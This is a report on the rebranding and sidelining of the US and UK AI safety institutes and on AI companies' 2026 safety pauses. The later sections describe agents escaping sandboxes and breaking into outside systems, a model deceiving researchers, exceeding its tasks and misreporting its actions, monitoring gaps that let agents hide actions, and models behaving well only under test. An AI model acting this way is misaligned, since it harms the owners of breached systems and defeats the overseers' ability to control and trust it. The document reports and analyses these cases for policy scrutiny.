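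| Companies | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |

The word "demonstrable" could exclude a lot of work. Suppose a tester suspects that a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, but cannot yet point to any harm. At the old institute, investigating this emerging risk was clearly part of the job. A cautious manager at CAISI could tell the tester to work on something else until the danger was easier to demonstrate.

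CAISI's duty to resist foreign regulation also conflicts with its testing. If its staff publish a serious flaw in an American model, they give foreign regulators a reason to restrict that model. Lutnick did not say which duty should come first. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the new body as focusing more on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating its safety.

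### The White House takes a closer interest

In April 2026 the White House asked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign as CAISI's director a few days after he started. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report, says some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that Raman, who runs NIST, then also became CAISI's acting director.

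On 2 June Trump issued an order creating a separate process for testing how well AI models can hack. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order does not mention CAISI. The agencies in charge only have to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director.

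Within days, officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of models while the government carried out the order. The instruction was most closely associated with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who wanted security to play a bigger part in testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA now both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. By September the White House had not published the voluntary framework it had finished in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

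The government also took little notice of CAISI when restricting exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the technology days beforehand, but that a contest among presidential advisers decided the outcome. In those conditions, technical staff who find something important still need a powerful official who is willing to listen.

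The centre got its third name that autumn. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", on the grounds that the new term captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six functions as Lutnick's statement, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the centre's stated mandate did not change in late 2026.

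The centre's place in the government did change. In October the White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said the move would bring them closer to decisions on AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials who said staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear the centre will soften its findings to suit the AI industry, while others expect the White House connection to bring it attention and money.

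The administration gave two larger jobs to groups outside the centre. Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force will coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Under a voluntary accord with the White House, the leading companies will pay for audits of their own safety controls. They have promised to hire the auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The centre's staff already know how to test these models and do not need the companies' fees.

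### The work under the new names

The American staff carried on with much of their old work, as a comparison of three dates shows.

| | End of 2024 | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | Anthropic and OpenAI | Both renegotiated; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI added | No reported cancellations |
| Tests | Joint tests with Britain of new Anthropic and OpenAI models | More than 40 completed | Continuing |
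| Assessments of models | Published | Published | Mostly halted |
| Annual money from Congress | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million |
| Permanent director | Elizabeth Kelly | Chris Fall | None |

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give testers versions of a model with some or all of its safeguards removed. Testers can then measure what the model can do, rather than how often it refuses. NIST took down the announcement of the three new agreements on White House instructions, but the testing continued.

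The official priorities gave little indication of all this. In March 2026 NIST (2026) presented five "focus areas" for CAISI. The first was the spread and adoption of AI throughout the American economy, and testing was not among them. That May, NIST's consortium of outside organisations replaced "safety" in its name with "innovation and adoption". Yet FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists bias, a subject Kyle had ruled out in Britain, among the topics of the consortium's six new working groups.

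Some projects outlasted both changes of name. In February 2025 the old institute and Scale AI announced a partnership to develop tests, and they finished the first one in autumn 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered correctly about half the time. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered.

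The Associated Press therefore overstates the change when it says that the centre has stopped publishing its research. NIST's page also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the White House had ordered the halt. But if the centre is now allowed to report only on foreign models, its reports will not cover the domestic models that Americans use most.

In October, the centre's staff worked with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to publish ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). The practices deal with AI agents that act without instructions and get round their operators' controls. This closely resembles the loss of control in the British founding announcement. Lutnick had not included it among his examples of demonstrable risks, but OpenAI's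 agents had since demonstrated it by breaking into Hugging Face.

There is good evidence that Britain's institute kept testing frontier models. Transformer found that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found, and none from CAISI. These accounts include only the findings the companies chose to credit, and CAISI may have reported some of its own in secret. Still, the British institute would not have found these vulnerabilities if it had abandoned difficult technical work to focus on the crimes that ministers cared about most.

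Money probably explains part of the difference. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. It puts CAISI's funding at $15 million, which includes half of a two-year loan. The Associated Press counts only the $10 million from Congress and reports that the British budget is about eight times as large. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80–90 million.

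### Narrower, or rescued?

Carvao (2025) argues that the American renaming was a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. Critics of the British change focused more on defence. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute took the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to military uses of frontier AI, which AI Now considers risky in themselves. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes the British change as a move from preventing harm to fighting attacks.

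The British mandate became narrower. In 2023, for example, the institute could have checked whether a new model systematically gave worse financial advice to people with foreign names before it was released. After February 2025 such problems fell to regulators, who have legal powers but usually get access to a model only when the public does.

MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the American change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, with support from both parties. There are good reasons for this view. Republicans had campaigned against Biden's AI policy, and in February 2025 the press reported that cuts at NIST might gut the institute. Lutnick could have closed it, but he kept a body that included some of Washington's best technical staff, among them Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust.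 A year later it had agreements with three more developers, and OpenAI was asking the government to strengthen it.

The ability to test models, like NATO's military command, was useful for more than its original purpose. A safety researcher can use an experiment to judge whether a model is dangerous, and a trade official can use the same results to judge whether China is catching up. This helped the American staff survive Lutnick's review, but it also made their work attractive to officials who wanted to control it. By the summer of 2026, Cairncross and his allies had given the NSA much of the authority that CAISI might have expected. The British institute worked with its country's security agencies from the start of its new role, and appears to have gained influence from them. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director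 in September 2025. The institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister.

### Whether a law would have protected them

Neither institute had a statute of its own. In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate to make the British institute independent of ministers, but it was still part of his department when he renamed it three months later. Lutnick needed only a press statement to replace Raimondo's institute, because Congress had never defined its purpose.

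The House science committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill to put CAISI into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) explains that the bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032 and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thought this too little and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. Even if Congress paid the full $20 million, the centre would have about a quarter of the British institute's budget.

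A statute would have stopped Lutnick from rewriting the institute's functions on his own. It might also have protected the name, since Trump's order on "Super Intelligence" covers only "non-statutory documents". It would have kept the assessments public only if Congress had required their publication. An ordinary statute would not have saved Burns's job, since a president can usually remove such officials. It also would not have stopped Trump from giving the NSA its own testing programme. Developers could still ignore the centre's advice unless Congress made some of it binding.

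A law can also make a bad mission harder to change. If Congress had written Lutnick's six functions into law in 2025, a later president who wanted the centre to cooperate with foreign regulators would have to persuade Congress to remove the centre's duty to resist them.

The British institute has no statutory basis, but it has had more money and steadier support than the American one. Political backing mattered more than legal form in these two cases, at least over three years. But ministers can withdraw that backing, and a later minister could close the British institute with little more than Kyle needed to rename it.

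## What the companies did in 2026 when safety was costly

A mission statement is easy to write, so a better guide to a company's purpose is what it does when safety would delay a product or leave expensive chips idle. In the second half of 2026, for example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each stopped or postponed some of their work, although the American government was not asking them to slow down.

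### AI agents that left their test environments

An AI agent is a model that can act on a computer by itself, for instance by running programs or opening web pages. Developers train and test agents in sandboxes, restricted environments meant to keep them away from other people's systems. An agent may go through a gap in the sandbox if something outside would help it get a good score on a test.

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI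 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions.

Each case involved two failures: the sandbox had a gap, and the model used it. Engineers can close a gap in days, but a model that looks for gaps will probably keep looking after that one is closed.

### What the companies stopped

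| When (2026) | What stopped | For how long | Before or after publicity | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | After the Hugging Face break-in became public | Training resumed |
| August | Anthropic: external tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Announced after Anthropic disclosed its break-ins | The training pause was temporary, but it is unclear when the tests restarted |
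| By mid-September | Meta: the release of a Muse model | Unknown | Zuckerberg mentioned it during the debate about slowing down | Meta had introduced a more advanced Muse model by mid-October |
| 20 September | OpenAI: training its most capable models and letting them use tools | 11 days | Before the public knew of that month's incident | Training resumed on 1 October |
| Late September | OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Permanently | Apparently before the press reported it | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

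As far as outsiders know, the companies' managers made all five decisions. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's explanation at length but does not mention the board's Safety and Security Committee. Nobody has publicly credited Anthropic's trust with the company's pauses either. We can therefore learn more from these cases about the managers than about the bodies above them that are meant to guard the mission.

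OpenAI spent much of the September pause attacking its own defences. It had teams of agents try to escape from its sandboxes, and they found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI patched the flaws, cut off internet access and improved its monitoring. It also reported a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on, so other companies benefited too.

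OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so anyone relying on its earlier announcement would have thought training was still paused. The day before the October announcement, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. The public therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own claim that it was safe to resume.

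*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Researchers had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, which made the fault more serious because nobody would be watching when it exceeded its instructions.

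OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out, depending on the planned day in October. In the meantime it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also reaches the "Critical" level for hacking in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at this level could, for example, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given a general instruction.

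OpenAI's policy still contained a relevant written promise. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that OpenAI must have safeguards in place while developing a Critical model, and should halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The August pause came while OpenAI was deciding whether GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, so the rule may have contributed to the pause. But a company can specify safeguards much faster than outsiders can check that they work.

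### What the pauses cost

None of the companies has published the cost, but OpenAI's financial results give a rough upper limit on what it wasted in its 11 days. Its revenue and adjusted operating loss in the third quarter imply total costs of nearly $21 billion, or about $2.5 billion every 11 days. Only part of this can have been wasted, because OpenAI was still running ChatGPT and used some of its computing power for the escape tests.

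Delaying a product can cost a company more than leaving chips idle. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If a new model would add $1 billion a month to a company's sales, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $1.5 billion in sales, plus whatever the company loses from customers who switch to a rival for good. Anthropic's August pauses cannot have delayed its products much, because it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, a few weeks after announcing them. Its refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February probably cost it more than either pause, since by its own estimate the refusal put multiple billions of dollars of revenue at risk.

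### Two calls to slow down

In June, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), Anthropic wanted its global peers to agree first and the agreement to be enforceable. Fudan University (2026) omits this important condition when it describes the suggestion as a call for the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause.

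Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Moran, who covered the company's listing, quotes Amodei's main argument that even "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to make them safer. The year's pauses were far shorter than that. OpenAI paused for 11 days, or 3 per cent of one year, while its competitors carried on.

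Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down, and pointed to Meta's own delay as an example of caution. Employees also called for a slowdown, in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They may have more influence than most people who sign letters, since in 2023 OpenAI's staff got their chief executive reinstated by threatening to leave. But many of them own shares that could lose value in a long slowdown.

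Donald Trump refused to help, saying on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to supervise safety. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and its main commitments concern how companies check their work rather than the pace of development.

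Trump's position made it much harder to meet the condition Anthropic had set in June, because an industry-wide slowdown would be difficult to enforce without the American government. Competition law may also discourage rivals from agreeing among themselves to hold back products. A company that sincerely promises to slow down only if everyone else does may therefore never have to.

### Anthropic's prospectus and Amodei's pledge

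Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October as ruling out the company slowing down on its own. According to Yeni Şafak, the company warned investors that its precautions might let less careful rivals improve their models faster. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warned that once AI systems help to build their successors, new models may arrive too quickly for it to test and safeguard them. A safety-minded company would presumably want to pause in that situation.

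On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised much more. He said the company would pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". It would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times. He did not make this conditional on what competitors did.

The two statements partly concern different things. If Anthropic finishes training a model in March but is not confident enough to release it until May, it has kept Amodei's promise. But if another team starts training the next model in April, the frontier moves as fast as before. Amodei's essay was about slowing that whole sequence, which the prospectus treats as the industry's job.

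Amodei's pledge and the safety policy Anthropic adopted in February are harder to reconcile on training. The pledge requires the company to stop training a model if it cannot be confident that continuing is safe, even when a rival is two months behind, but the policy does not. The pledge is stricter but weaker as a commitment, because Amodei made it in a message on the day of the listing and Anthropic itself decides when it is confident. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) compares Anthropic's purpose, which the prospectus mentions 42 times, with Google's old motto, "Don't be evil". Google paid a record penalty over privacy eight years after its own listing, despite the motto.

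Amodei argued that the listing would strengthen Anthropic's resolve by improving its finances. The argument has some merit, because Anthropic expected about $79.4 billion from the offering and can use some of it to wait. But investors had paid $83 a share, and trading opened at $111.50, which valued the company at around $2 trillion, or about 29 times its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. Compartamos's new shareholders had paid 27 times annual earnings, a far lower price relative to revenue. Investors who bid up Anthropic's shares on the day of the pledge evidently did not expect it to cost them much, or thought caution would be good for business.

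### Purpose or self-interest?

The pauses are some evidence that purpose still affected conduct. No regulator is known to have ordered them, and Trump had made clear that he did not want the industry to slow down. OpenAI held back its most advanced model while competing with Anthropic for business customers and trying to raise money. Anthropic stopped some of its work six months after dropping its pledge to pause. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that nobody had forced it to drop the pledge. OpenAI paused even though "safely" no longer appeared in the mission in its tax return. Both companies were more cautious than these changes to their texts suggested.

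But any company whose software breaks into other people's computers has ordinary reasons to stop it. The software might next damage the company's own systems or give thieves a way in. Victims can sue. Moran notes that a group of advocacy organisations is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Insurance would not remove the risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning, in its prospectus, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

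Fear of regulation explains less, at least at the federal level, because Trump had rejected new guardrails before OpenAI began its September pause. But Congress and state officials, including California's attorney general, were still a threat.

Critics who accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its models by calling them dangerous, could say the same of the pauses. The accusation fits the calls for a slowdown better than it fits OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, because few businesses would want to buy a model after reading that it had deceived its developers. But for the same reason, the decision may have been simple quality control. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and OpenAI wants companies to trust its models with invoices and financial records.

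The way the September pause ended also suggests that OpenAI stopped mainly for security reasons. The repairs it described make it harder for a model to escape a sandbox, but do not make the model less inclined to try. If OpenAI had stopped mainly because it was worried about what its models were becoming, 11 days would have been a very short time to resolve that worry.

Both motives were probably at work, and in 2026 they mostly led to the same decisions. That is good for the people whose computers the agents might have reached next, but it makes the year a weak test of purpose. The managers stopped briefly for a problem that was already hurting others and embarrassing the company, which does not show whether they would accept a long delay for a danger that only their own researchers could see.

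A case of that kind would distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose researchers discover that a new model behaves well only when it recognises a test. The model has not escaped, no customer has complained, and the researchers need four months to fix the problem. A company concerned mainly with security and lawsuits would probably release the model with extra monitoring, while one that put its mission first would wait. Such a case is plausible because Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

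Records of the 2026 decisions would also help. It matters whether safety researchers or lawyers first proposed stopping, and whether they did so before a journalist called. It also matters whether OpenAI had set a condition in advance for resuming, and kept to it when managers wanted their models back. The outside evaluators that both companies have promised to admit could find this out and publish it, if they are free to.

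Unannounced pauses would be better evidence than any in the table, because a company gets no public credit for them. There may have been a few. For instance, the delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested became public only because Musk had sued.
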